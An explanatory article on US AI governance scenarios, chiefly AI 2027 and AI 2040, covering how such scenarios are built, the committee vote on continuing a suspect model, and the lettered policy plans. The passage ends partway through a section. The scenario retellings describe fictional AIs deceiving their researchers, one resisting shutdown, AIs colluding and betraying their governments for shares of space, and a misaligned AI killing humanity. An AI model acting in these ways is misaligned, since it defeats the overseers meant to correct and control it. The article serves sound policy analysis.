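# Scenarios for US AI governance to 2029: the paths they map and the decisions that divide them

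## What an AI governance scenario is and how it is built

An AI governance scenario is a detailed account of one possible future in which governments and companies decide how fast to develop artificial intelligence and under what rules. The writers name the actors, date the events by month or year, and try to make each step follow from the one before, so that a reader who disagrees can point to the step that looks wrong. Armed forces write similar scenarios for hypothetical wars. Since 2025, several groups have written scenarios for AI policy in the United States.

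The best known of these accounts is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025 and followed with *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. The AI Futures Project is a small American nonprofit funded mostly by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-maker, and one large individual donor. Its executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, previously worked on governance at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. He and his co-authors expect the race to build AI smarter than people to end in human extinction or in a tiny group holding power permanently, and they want governments to slow it down. They are therefore advocates as well as forecasters, which may affect how they grade other people's plans. Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

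### The vocabulary

Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best humans at practically every intellectual task. In an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, a law and national security publication, Kokotajlo gave Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, as an example of AI that falls short of this. He said Fable may beat the best people at some kinds of task, but definitely not at all of them.

In automated AI research, AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human labour, writing the code, running the experiments and interpreting the results. *AI 2027* describes a halfway stage, reached by June 2027, in which a fictional American company called OpenBrain has 250,000 copies of its model writing and testing code, and sending all the human researchers home would slow the work by half.

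The scenario uses a multiplier to measure the effect. A multiplier of 1.5, its figure for early 2026, means that a company's algorithms improve as much in one week with AI help as they would in a week and a half without it. By June 2027 the multiplier is 10. Overall progress speeds up less than that, because only about half of it comes from better algorithms. The other half comes from adding hardware, which continues at the ordinary pace. Averaging ten times the normal speed with normal speed gives 5.5, which the scenario rounds to five.

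An intelligence explosion, also called takeoff, is a possible period of very fast AI progress. Eli Lifland, another *AI 2027* author, described it on episode 50 (2026) of AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, as a loop in which more capable systems do research faster and faster research makes them more capable. In *AI 2027*, progress from an AI that can do the best programmer's job to superintelligence takes nine months, from March to December 2027. *AI 2027* says the pace that year could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster, so the government could have anywhere from weeks to years to pass a law.

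Compute is the specialised chips and datacentres that companies use to train and run AI. In the story, American companies hold 70 per cent of the world's compute in August 2027, and China holds 10 per cent. Compute limits how fast research goes because testing new ideas requires it. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that, as a rough guess, ten times the compute makes research about three times as fast, and a hundred times the compute makes it about ten times as fast.

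A lead is the number of months by which one company or country is ahead of the next in AI capability. Kokotajlo put the American lead over China at about six months in August 2026. In the autumn of the fictional 2027, that lead is two months. A company two months ahead can pause for two months of safety testing before a rival that keeps going catches up.

A decision point is a moment in a scenario when a named person or body makes a choice and the story branches. In *AI 2027*, a committee of company and government officials must decide whether to keep using an AI that may be misaligned, meaning it has goals its makers did not intend. In *AI 2040*, the president who takes office in January 2029 makes the choice.

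### Two ways to build one

Scenario writers can avoid guessing what anyone will decide by starting with the main uncertainties and combining their possible outcomes. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) does this with six "critical uncertainties": how capable AI becomes, how widely companies and countries share in building and using the best systems, whether those systems stay secure and under control, how much people adopt them, whether they displace workers, and how far nations cooperate. Each uncertainty gets a score from 1 to 5, and a scenario is a set of six scores with a story written around it.

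Each added uncertainty multiplies the number of possible futures. The first edition, which the office developed in 2023, had five uncertainties with two extremes each, which gave 32 combinations. The analysts checked every outcome against every other and threw out the combinations that made no sense, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 edition separated job losses from adoption to make the sixth uncertainty, but kept the number of scenarios at five. Convergence Analysis, a research group that reviewed these methods, describes a much larger case, a study by Kilian and colleagues that used 14 features of the future with 47 possible values among them. That produced 15,116,544 combinations, and the researchers needed expert forecasts and a computer to narrow them to four.

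| Narrative | AI's abilities by 2030 | The rest of the world |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better than humans at a minority of cognitive tasks | Limited use, few job losses, most harms contained |
| Open Frontier | As in Slow Burn | Models that anyone can download nearly match the best; misuse spreads |
| Augmented Growth | Equal to most humans at most cognitive tasks | Humans stay involved, allies share safety standards, the economy booms |
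| Transformation Economy | As in Augmented Growth | AI displaces many workers and the profits largely go abroad |
| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | The US and China race, and misaligned systems gain a hold on critical infrastructure |

Slow Burn and Open Frontier show why it is useful to score capability, distribution and security separately. Both scenarios score 1 on capability, but Slow Burn scores 3 on distribution and 4 on security, while Open Frontier scores 5 and 2. AI systems are about equally capable in both, but Open Frontier is considerably more dangerous because far more people have them.

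The Government Office for Science deliberately left UK government intervention out of its five scenarios, so that a department can test its own policy in all five and see where it fails. It also gives no likelihoods. Other governments do act, agreeing on standards in one scenario and racing in another, but each scenario fixes what they do, so the reader cannot compare what would follow from different choices by a president or committee.

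The AI Futures Project worked forwards from the present instead. For *AI 2027*, it wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until it reached an ending. It then scrapped that draft and repeated the process. It drew on comments from more than 100 people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which each player takes the role of, for example, a government or a company and pursues its interests. After finishing one ending, it returned to the committee's decision and wrote a second, more hopeful branch from there.

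A writer who always picks the most likely next step will leave out too many surprises, a problem Lifland described on AXRP. Suppose that in any given month there is a 3 per cent chance of something really wild. The writer will leave it out every time, yet the chance of at least one such event over two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52 per cent, so a story in which nothing wild ever happens is itself slightly unlikely. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably has too few surprises for this reason. Each added detail also makes the complete story less probable. *AI 2027* had to give its AI particular goals, for instance, and Lifland recalled putting the chance of that exact set at perhaps 10 or 20 per cent.

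Some writers mix the two methods. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, starts with two variables: whether progress is fast or gradual, and whether one actor or many control it. It combines these with some further factors to produce five scenarios, each of which runs forward in time and then splits into two endings. In the Plateau scenario, the split comes when a leading company bets on an enormous training run in 2027. Either the run disappoints and investors pull out, or it works and criminals have powerful hacking tools within months. This fork depends on a technical result that nobody chose. The forks that matter most for deciding what Washington should do are the ones where somebody has a choice.

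### Forecasts and recommendations

A scenario that steps forward through time may be predictive, describing the expected course of events, or prescriptive, describing a recommended course and its expected results. The two look much alike on the page. *AI 2027* is predictive, and the stated goal in its introduction is "predictive accuracy". *AI 2040* is "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the US and China agree in 2029 to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040.

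A prescriptive scenario also contains a forecast. *AI 2040* recommends actions for governments and predicts what will happen if they take them. It does not predict that governments will take them, and Timewell, in a summary for business executives, reports that its authors put the chance of Plan A happening at only 3 to 15 per cent. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the text of *AI 2027* to make it readable, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that America makes only good choices in the scenario, while everyone else behaves naturally and tries to thwart America whenever that benefits them.

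Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that governments adopt a plan, and a 70 per cent chance that it works if they do. The whole scenario then has a 7 per cent chance of coming true, which makes it a poor forecast. The plan could still be the best advice available if every alternative would work less than 70 per cent of the time once adopted. It is fair to object that a plan isn't worth pursuing because Congress will never pass it, but the authors have already conceded most of that point. An explanation of how China would cheat is more damaging, because it challenges their prediction that the plan would work if adopted.

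Readers can also mistake a forecast for advice. In the hopeful branch of *AI 2027*, the committee slows down for a while and humans stay in control. *AI 2027* includes a note headed "The slowdown ending is not a recommendation". Its authors do think slowing down was the better choice at that fork, but they wrote the branch as the most likely way for things to turn out well from a bad position. Co-author Eli Lifland agreed on the AXRP podcast that humanity gets luckier in it than it should, so a government that copied it could not count on the same result.

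The date in the title also caused trouble. In November 2025 the authors added a note explaining that 2027 had been the year they thought most likely for human-level AI. Their medians, the dates by which they gave it a 50% chance of arriving, were somewhat later. Kokotajlo told a reader in a comment thread on the AI Futures Project blog that his median had been 2028.

### Scenario scrutiny

In October 2025, between its two big scenarios, the AI Futures Project published *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, a short post on the practice that connects them. The post asks anyone with a policy proposal to try writing a plausible, detailed story in which the proposal makes the world better. If they can't, something is probably wrong with the proposal. Civil servants use the British scenarios to test a policy against five ready-made worlds, whereas scenario scrutiny starts with one policy and involves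 writing a believable world in which it succeeds.

The writer keeps asking what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium. In equilibrium, every actor is already doing what best serves its interests, given what the others are doing and the limits on what it can do. If a country in the story could gain by breaking a treaty but doesn't, the writer needs to explain why.

The post's fullest example is a law that makes AI developers strictly liable, so that they pay for the harm their systems cause even if they were not careless. The test begins with the future the tester expects anyway, and the post uses its authors' own forecast. In that forecast, it is 2027 and OpenBrain is using a system called Agent-4 internally to speed up its research fifty-fold, but cannot tell whether Agent-4 is aligned. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind.

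Suppose Congress had passed the law in 2026. OpenBrain could still either press on with Agent-4 and risk losing control of it, or shut it down, lose the speed-up and let DeepCent overtake it. The equilibrium question rules out an easy solution, because DeepCent has every reason to keep going while OpenBrain pauses. The tester then looks for a way the law would change OpenBrain's decision, and it is hard to find one. OpenBrain has not released Agent-4, so there are no customers to sue. After a catastrophe there may be no courts, and an award of damages would not slow DeepCent. The law might have stopped some risky public releases earlier, according to the paper, but it does not change the decision that determines how the scenario ends.

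The demonstration is neat but a little quick. A company that expected to pay for disasters might have spent more on safety for years before Agent-4 existed, and the post gives that kind of effect a single sentence. The result also depends heavily on the starting story. The post accepts that someone who worries mainly about criminals misusing AI will start from a future in which the courts still function, and that liability law may work well there. It also accepts that liability might be one useful part of a larger package, but it asks supporters to describe a future in which the law makes the difference, and to be honest about how far that future departs from what they expect.

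Other proposals run into problems sooner. Retraining programmes helped workers through earlier waves of automation, but AI that can do all knowledge work may soon be able to do the jobs that people retrain for. The proposal to "beat China" has no obvious next step. The post quotes the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who asks what the winner would do with a year's head start: hack the Chinese projects, bomb them, sell them the technology, or just enjoy the economic growth.

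Drafting *AI 2040* also revealed an oversight to its authors. They wanted the US and China to agree to a pause before AI could fully take over coding, but noticed that a robust agreement would need verification, ways for each country to check on the other without trusting its word. Much of the technology for this did not exist, so they added earlier in the story a crash programme to develop it. The programme also moved up their list of real-world priorities.

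Passing the test does not make a policy good. The AI Futures Project compares the test to asking a construction firm for blueprints, which would not be enough to win the contract. A reader of the post objected that leaders such as Donald Trump often act on ego or whim, so a test that assumes everyone follows their interests will mislead. The reply on the project's blog was that equilibrium is a sanity check on plans, not a claim about how the world really works. A plan may depend on a president acting against his own interests if its author explains why he probably will.

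## AI 2027: one committee chooses between racing and slowing

*AI 2027* reaches its decision point in October 2027. A committee of ten must decide whether OpenBrain, the fictional company that leads American AI, should keep using Agent-4, a model the company's own researchers suspect of working against them. The story up to then shows how such an important decision fell to a small group.

### From one company to one committee

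In late 2025, OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its American rivals. China is short of chips because of US export controls, and in mid-2026 the General Secretary of its Communist Party starts to nationalise AI research. Over the next year, China's best researchers join a collective led by one company, DeepCent, and most of the country's new AI chips go to a guarded site at the Tianwan nuclear power station.

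When OpenBrain trains Agent-2 in January 2027, it keeps the model in-house and tells only about 50 federal officials what the model can do. Fifteen work in the White House, and the rest come from the defence and energy departments, the cybersecurity agency and the AI safety institute. None is from Congress. OpenBrain wants to stay on good terms with the executive branch because no other body could realistically stop it. The AI Futures Project explains in a note that Congress and the courts would move too slowly, know too little, and be too divided or too ready to defer to the president.

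In February a member of the government raises the idea of nationalising OpenBrain. The President's advisers, who are tech industry leaders, warn him that this would destroy the source of America's advantage, and he settles for stricter security terms in the company's defence contract. The terms come too late to stop Chinese agents, who use an insider's access to copy Agent-2 in under two hours. The President orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage. Both countries move forces around Taiwan.

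After the theft, the White House gets more involved month by month, mostly to protect secrets. Military and intelligence staff join OpenBrain's security team. From May, everyone who works on the models needs a security clearance, and OpenBrain sidelines or fires some foreigners, some people with suspect politics, and people sympathetic to AI safety, who might become whistleblowers. In August the government wiretaps employees and catches the last Chinese spy. It also makes contingency plans to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct private industry, to take rival companies' datacentres and give them to OpenBrain. The Pentagon draws up plans for strikes on datacentres in China. Diplomats consider an arms control treaty, but officials would rather widen the US lead, and China's overtures lead to no agreement.

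Outsiders have little influence in these months. In July the trailing American companies see that they can't compete and ask for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain, but the President already supports OpenBrain. OpenBrain had promised to show its models to Britain's AI safety institute before deployment, then defined deployment to exclude internal use.

In September OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is deceiving them, though each sign could have an innocent explanation. The researchers ask the company to shelve the model and go back to its predecessor, but its leaders hesitate because DeepCent is only two months behind. Then a whistleblower gives the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*.

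Congress sends subpoenas to officials, executives and researchers. Many legislators, especially in the opposition party, say stopping AI is their top priority, and 20 per cent of Americans call AI the country's most important problem. European leaders accuse the US of creating a rogue AI and hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them. None of this produces a law or a treaty before the committee votes.

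### The vote

The White House worries about a misaligned AI, a private company with too much power, and job losses, so it amends its contract with OpenBrain to create the Oversight Committee. It considers replacing the chief executive with someone it trusts, but drops the idea after employees protest. Company leaders therefore sit on the committee alongside several government employees. *AI 2027* doesn't name the members or say how many seats each side holds, so readers can't tell whether votes split between company and government. All the members stand to lose power if the research slows.

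The worried researchers want OpenBrain to stop all internal use of Agent-4. They argue that years of progress are now happening in weeks and that the whole project depends on a model that may be misaligned, so continuing to trust it carries a serious chance of AI takeover. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive. They add that a slowdown would give up the American lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty, and they consider both extreme and unlikely. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes giving Agent-4 more safety training and closer monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.

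The committee votes 6–4 in both endings, to keep using Agent-4 in the race ending and to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending. If the same ten people vote in both, only two vote differently. The AI Futures Project attributes the vote to slow down to public pressure and the members' own fears, but both are also present in the race ending. Campaigners and officials can learn from the story how close such a vote might be, but not much about what would swing it.

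### The race ending

OpenBrain makes some quick fixes, the warning signs go away, and the committee relaxes. By November 2027 DeepCent is three months behind. China's General Secretary fears that the US could soon overthrow his government, and his own safety researchers have frightened him about misalignment, so he offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause. Most Americans want to negotiate, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why he would stop while he is winning. He agrees with them and rejects the offer, even though the case for racing in October had rested partly on a treaty being unlikely.

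During 2028, officials keep their formal powers but almost always do what OpenBrain's AI recommends. The armed forces bring it into their operations because it has convinced them that China is building terrifying weapons, and the Chinese AI makes the same case about the United States in Beijing. Both governments open special economic zones, where they waive the usual rules and AI directs factory construction. The 2028 presidential election does not appear in the ending, and its result would hardly matter by then.

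In 2029 the two countries agree to end their arms build-up and replace both AIs with a single successor, which is supposed to help both nations flourish. The AIs proposed this deal, and the real compromise is between them. Presidents and managers keep their jobs only as a formality until the successor kills humanity in 2030.

### The slowdown ending

After the vote to slow down, OpenBrain restricts Agent-4 and brings in several dozen outside researchers, who find enough evidence to shut it down. Congress approves a few payments for displaced workers. In November 2027 the President uses the Defense Production Act to close the AI projects of the five leading American rivals and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's compute rises from 20 to 50 per cent. The rivals' chief executives don't sue, because they get places in the merged project.

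The committee expands to include five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. Every member must approve any change to the document that sets out the AI's goals and rules. The full committee's orders outrank those of any one member, and members can read each other's conversations with the AI. These rules make it hard for one member to turn the AI against the others, but they give nobody outside the committee a say.

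By December America has lost its lead because of the slowdown, and China, which fears falling behind for good, considers going to war if it can't get a mutual slowdown. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international regulator. Neither government wants to appear to give in, and neither trusts the technical checks to keep the other honest, so they do nothing. OpenBrain has five times as much compute as DeepCent and pulls ahead again. In February 2028 its new AI, Safer-3, sets out three strategies for the President: hold back, race hard, or make a deal. He chooses to race, so the slowdown that gives this ending its name lasts a few months.

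During the 2028 election, a committee that includes the President controls an AI that is the best campaign adviser in the world. The committee's members support different candidates, and they agree to give both major parties equal access to the AI, partly on principle and partly because somebody would probably blow the whistle if they didn't. The Vice President is running for President and trails badly in March. He campaigns on having prevented a dangerous superintelligence. Both parties promise a basic income to people who lose their jobs.

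A treaty with China in July rescues his campaign. It ends the danger of war, and each country starts to replace its AI chips with new ones that can run only a jointly designed AI, which will enforce the terms. But China's AI is misaligned and has secretly betrayed its government in exchange for a share of the resources in space. America's AI reports the whole bargain to the White House, while Chinese leaders hear only about the peace treaty. Because the agreement depends on deceiving one of its signatories, it is a poor model for real diplomacy.

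By September the Vice President is five points ahead, and he goes on to win the election easily. At town halls, voters ask him who controls the AIs, and he describes the committee vaguely as a group of experts. When his opponent says Congress should be in charge, he answers that Congress is too slow.

In 2029 most people are much better off, but the committee still controls the AIs. The AI Futures Project doesn't think this can last. People would eventually understand how much power the committee has and demand it back, and the members would then have to give it up or end democracy to keep it. The project finds both outcomes plausible. A member who favours democracy might warn Congress or the press. If the committee is divided, the AIs won't be working for one side only, so Congress could still have real influence. But the project expects that the members would have fought most of this out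 among themselves in 2028, before the public was aware of the issue.

### What the fork depends on

Ten people can have this choice only if several conditions hold at once, and the first is that one American company is well ahead of the others. The committee has authority over OpenBrain only, but everybody else is months behind, so stopping OpenBrain stops the most advanced American work. If another American company were only a few weeks behind, a vote to slow down would mainly decide which company finished first. The government could merge the companies, as it does in the slowdown ending, but the AI Futures Project concedes that this would be a huge political and legal nightmare if their chief executives resisted.

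The committee's choice also depends on someone noticing the danger in time and making it public. The AI Futures Project thinks it very plausible that researchers would miss this kind of deception. Even in the scenario, the evidence is circumstantial, and the public learns of it only through a leak, months after OpenBrain began removing the employees who seemed most likely to leak. Without a warning, the committee might not exist, and it would have nothing to vote on if it did.

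The last assumption is that a small group can stop the work and enforce that decision. The committee's power comes from a contract, and no statute specifies what it must do with a dangerous model. It can act within days, which suits a scenario in which weeks matter. But two changed votes can reverse the outcome, and nobody outside the committee can appeal.

### The endings as advice

The AI Futures Project recommends neither ending and rejects many of the choices in both. In a note, it says it hopes the events it depicts never happen. It also says that the slowdown ending relies on optimistic assumptions about how easy alignment is, and that Anthropic and OpenAI seem to be aiming for something similar. It invites the two companies to write their own ten-page scenario.

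Max Harms, an AI alignment researcher, objects that the slowdown ending needs several lucky breaks. Five events in the plot could qualify. A divided committee stops on circumstantial evidence. An enlarged team of researchers produces an aligned AI by January 2028, about three months after the vote. Rival companies give up their compute without a lawsuit, China doesn't attack while it is level with America, and the people who control the AI don't use it to seize power. If each event had a 70 per cent chance and they were independent, all five would happen about 17 per cent of the time. The figures are only illustrative, but they show why a government shouldn't rely on a series of lucky breaks.

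The team also drafted, but never published, an ending much closer to what it wanted. In that version, the leading American and Chinese projects both stop when they find flagrant misalignment. The two governments sign a treaty, negotiated by people rather than AIs, to pause work on AI smarter than humans, and they enforce it by controlling compute. The pause lasts one to twenty years, possibly longer, while the best researchers try many approaches to alignment. Rules make the project's use of AI transparent, prevent any one party from having private access to an AI without safeguards, and give a wide range of groups a formal role in running the project. At the end, a large part of humanity votes on what the AI should value.

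The authors dropped this ending because they couldn't make it feel realistic. By the standard in their later post on scenario scrutiny, that was a bad sign for the plan. One reader defended it by arguing that big political changes often sound absurd beforehand, and that few people would have believed a forecast that a Soviet leader would let the republics leave. That is a fair point about plausibility, but a treaty's supporters still need to explain why each government would sign and comply. The team tried again in *AI 2040*.

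### Three companies a month apart

At the start of 2026, several real American companies were competing for the lead, which made OpenBrain's dominance in AI 2027 look doubtful. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a variant of the scenario published on the AI Futures Project's blog, gives OpenBrain two strong rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each one month behind. Steven wrote it with substantial help from Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo.

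Close competition makes each company reluctant to slow down. It also pushes them to sell powerful models early to bring in revenue and investment, so the public sees the dangers sooner. In the spring of 2027, a hospital network uses NeuroMorph's model to update the software that dispenses medication, and four intensive-care patients die. Protests follow in several states. Congress, which barely legislates in *AI 2027*, passes a law requiring the companies to give the Department of Energy their most advanced models for national security testing and approves $1.5 billion for research on understanding and controlling AI.

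When the memo about Agent-4 leaks in October, Elaris and NeuroMorph merge. The President has OpenBrain's Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, test each other under the Energy Department's supervision. Government experts conclude that Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned, and the President, without a committee vote, orders OpenBrain to shut it down. Elara-3 can keep running under strict controls, so the country still has a comparable model. The President then uses the Defense Production Act to sell most of OpenBrain's compute to Elaris, the reverse of the merger in *AI 2027*. The White House sets up an Oversight Committee only after this.

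The crisis continues after the shutdown because copies of Agent-4 survive abroad and more than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, start using them. Washington threatens these countries with trade restrictions and offers 15 per cent of America's AI compute to countries that let US inspectors into their large datacentres. In return, it opens its own datacentres to inspection. In *AI 2027*, close allies such as Britain, Japan and France learned about Agent-4 from a newspaper. In this scenario, they get seats on the Oversight Committee and can vote on a limited set of decisions, such as those that might give the US a decisive military advantage.

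In December 2027 Iran attacks an Elaris datacentre in the United Arab Emirates with drones, and Russia and China warn that further AI progress could justify a nuclear response. By the end of the year, the US, China and a handful of other countries sign a treaty that shuts down about 90 per cent of the world's AI compute for the first few months of 2028. The treaty also bans AI research until late 2028, when a speed limit replaces the ban. A jointly designed AI enforces both the treaty and a secret deal that gives misaligned AIs three-quarters of space. The variant doesn't describe the 2028 election.

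Besides adding companies, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* assumes that Agent-4 resists being shut down, that alignment is slightly easier and that the government is somewhat more competent, so the extra companies don't explain all of these differences. Kokotajlo accepts the first of these three changes as a correction, and says it is a flaw in the slowdown ending that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies". He finds the move from crisis to grand treaty a bit too fast and too optimistic, though he says similar things happen quite often in the team's tabletop exercises. One reader doubted that four hospital deaths would prompt Washington to act, and guessed that it would take about 10,000.

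## AI 2040: an election, then five options in 2029

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a newly elected president makes the decision instead of a committee. The scenario leaves time for an election because AI develops more slowly than in *AI 2027*. Without intervention, AI research would become fully automated in 2030, three years later than in the earlier scenario. The business columnist Hamamoto (2026) reports in *What Is AI 2040?* that when the project began, its leader, Thomas Larsen, put roughly even odds on AI moving that fast or faster.

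### A law, an election and an inauguration

In the 2027 chapter, America has 165 million human workers and millions of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. AI systems don't yet build their own successors, but the companies are getting closer to that, and the strongest coding models refuse to help competitors, according to SmarterX's *The 90-Page Plan to Delay Superintelligent AI Until 2040*, a trade-press summary. Congress passes an AI Transparency Act, which changes little.

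The story assumes that Congress can agree on disclosure before limits, which seems likely enough. In March 2026 members of both parties introduced a real bill that would require developers of the largest models to publish information about how they train them. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) reported that AI companies had asked for a federal transparency rule so that they wouldn't have to follow a different one in each state.

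The story also assumes that disclosure doesn't slow anybody down. A law that only requires disclosure gives nobody the power to stop AI development, so a company can publish a long document about its latest model and start training the next one the same day. The AI Futures Project still sees value in transparency, since Plan A depends on it. But under Plan A, governments and rival companies can see nearly all AI research, and countries can agree to ban work that worries them.

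In *AI 2040*, the datacentres under construction by 2028 cost twice the US military budget, and most white-collar professions involve managing AI agents. The president and a few technology executives hold a growing share of power. AI becomes the biggest issue in the presidential election, and both candidates, in the AI Futures Project's words, "try out increasingly dramatic ideas on the campaign trail". In *The Coming AI Backlash*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, McGuire predicts that AI policy will be the most important issue in the real election too. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), predicts the same in *Special Edition*. McGuire concedes that AI doesn't appear on Gallup's latest list of the issues that matter most to voters.

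Voters could care a great deal about AI without pushing a president towards any of the five options. A reader of the project's blog pointed out that the story depends on US leaders believing, by 2028, that companies are racing to superintelligence and that AI policy can't be separated from China policy. Most politicians treat AI and China as separate subjects, and a candidate could promise to protect jobs from AI without mentioning China.

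The same reader asked why the government doesn't simply take over the AI companies, given that voters dislike them, the Defense Production Act might supply the authority, and the country has taken measures as drastic as banning alcohol. In *AI 2040*, the government takes over the companies only in Plan B, where the president merges the major companies' staff, chips and algorithms into one project to compete with China. None of the five options includes a takeover driven by voters' anger at the companies. This is a gap because a president who carried one out would directly control the pace of American research and could then race, negotiate or stop.

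According to SmarterX, the candidates converge on the five plans during the campaign, but the story divides only in the 2029 chapter, "Choose a Path", when the new president acts. Several conditions have to hold by then, including that the president isn't too late. In the racing branch, AI takes over the coding for AI research in early 2030, about a year after the inauguration. But Hamamoto reports that in September 2026 Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee there was about a 50 per cent chance of AI automating the whole research process by the end of 2028. In that case, the outgoing president would have to choose. When Rodriguez and Cox interviewed Kokotajlo, they placed the decision in 2028 or 2029, so either president could have to make it.

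The new president also inherits a large American lead over China in capability and compute, according to passages that the pseudonymous blogger hardlyworking1 quotes in *Executive summary*. Several of the options depend on that lead. Without it, a company would have no lead to use up, and China would have less reason to fear falling behind and therefore to accept a deal.

Finally, Plan A needs a president willing to defy the leading AI companies, which the AI Futures Project expects to oppose it strongly. The scenario assumes such a president because its rule is that America makes only good choices. hardlyworking1 thinks the rule is fair in a positive vision, but notes that it leaves open how anyone would build and keep political support for such large changes.

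### The five options

The options differ in whether the government acts, whether it treats China as an opponent or a partner, and whether AI progress slows or stops.

Under Plan D, the full-speed race, the government does little. The president promises "light-touch AI regulation to prioritize AI innovation", and the companies automate their research and race each other and China to superintelligence. They devote at least 1 per cent of their resources to safety; if they devoted less, the scenario would be Plan E. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the AI blogger Mowshowitz says he thinks the world is mostly still on the Plan D path.

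In Plan C, "burn the lead", the leading American developer slows down for at least a month and uses that part of its lead to work on safety, although no law requires it to. Plan C+ adds domestic regulation that slows development by at least two months, and the government may also use measures such as export controls. Neither plan involves sabotaging China's AI programme.

Eli Lifland wrote these definitions for a supplement that compares the plans, and his Plan C doesn't quite match the one in the story. In the story, the president promises strong regulation and spends a year talking to chief executives, China and other governments before the leading company grudgingly pauses. The supplement's estimates for Plan C apply instead to a company that slows down without regulation.

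Plan B is to confront China. The president merges the American companies' AI projects and announces a coalition, warning that countries that stay out "will become our adversaries". The United States sabotages China's AI programme to widen the American lead and spends the extra time on safety. Lifland distinguishes a version with physical attacks from one that uses only cyberattacks and interference with supply chains.

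Plans A and S both make China a partner. Under Plan A, the verified slowdown, the US and China agree to slow AI development, inspect each other's datacentres and open nearly all their AI research. AI keeps improving gradually and matches the top human experts only in 2035. Under Plan S, the halt, governments agree to indefinitely stop advancing the most capable AI, and they ban research into better algorithms. People can keep using existing models.

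Plans A and S would look much the same at first. In both, governments track down AI chips and check that nobody is using them for large new training runs, while existing models keep running. The plans diverge in 2030, when Plan A restarts research and Plan S doesn't. Even this difference may be temporary, because the versions of Plan S that AI 2040 favours would resume development once the world has had several years to plan. A president undecided between A and S could probably start with the same agreement. Keeping both A and B open would be much harder, because Plan A requires letting foreign inspectors into American datacentres, which Plan B doesn't allow.

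*AI 2040* refers readers of Plan D to the race ending of *AI 2027* and readers of Plan C to its slowdown ending. The Oversight Committee's choice in *AI 2027* is therefore roughly the choice between Plans D and C. In Plans B, A and S, the president uses powers that no company or contract committee has, such as the power to sign a treaty or order an attack.

### Two meanings of "burn the lead"

The plans' letter names are older than *AI 2040*. *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post by Marsh on the AI Futures Project's blog, explained the vocabulary that the team was already using internally. Plan B is also called "burn the lead" there. Under this plan, the US government builds a lead of at least a year, working with the AI projects that cooperate and sabotaging those that don't, such as Chinese ones. It then uses up the lead getting AI systems to do alignment research.

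*AI 2040* keeps this combination of sabotage and safety work as Plan B but calls it "Fight China", and uses "Burn the Lead" for Plan C. The new use makes some sense, because the companies in Marsh's Plan C also hope to get ahead and then spend their lead on alignment. But it could cause a serious misunderstanding, because a senator who favours "burning the lead" might mean either a voluntary pause by one American company or an attack on Chinese datacentres.

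*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives a third version, ranking the plans by how much political will they need and how much time they provide for safety work. Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and later co-wrote *AI 2040*.

| Letter | Marsh | Greenblatt | *AI 2040* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "International coordination": the US and China agree to slow down | Strong international cooperation provides about ten years | "Verified Slowdown" |
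| B | "Burn the lead": the US government builds a lead and sabotages uncooperative projects | The US government secures one to three years | "Fight China" |
| C | "Slowdown": companies with some concern about alignment race to gain time for it | The leading company uses its lead of two to nine months | "Burn the Lead" |
| D | "Race": the leading company isn't concerned about alignment | A small team inside a company gets limited compute for safety | "Race to ASI" (artificial superintelligence) |
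| S | No such plan | No such plan | "Shut It All Down" |

The letters mean roughly the same thing in all three lists, so they are more reliable than the nicknames for comparing plans. Greenblatt's Plan C, in which a company uses its lead for safety, resembles *AI 2040*'s "Burn the Lead". His Plan B is less specific than the Plan B in the other two lists, because he describes it by how much time the government secures. He also has a Plan E, below Plan D.

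Neither of the earlier lists has a Plan S, though Marsh mentions shutting everything down as an idea people propose, without giving it a letter. Plan A was therefore the most restrictive option in those lists, but *AI 2040* adds Plan S, which is more restrictive. Someone who objected to Plan A in 2025 for going too far might now see it as a compromise.

The word "slowdown" can also cause confusion, because *AI 2040* uses it for two different plans. The website calls Plan A "Verified Slowdown", but the appendix to the PDF edition has a chapter about Plan C called "The Slowdown". The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* includes a treaty but still belongs with Plan C, because the treaty comes only after both countries have raced. In Plan A, the governments reach their agreement before AI research is automated.

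### Barnett and Scher's tree

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), published fourteen months before *AI 2040*, divides the possible futures differently. It describes four scenarios and uses them to organise about 400 research questions. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that wants the world to be able to halt AI development.

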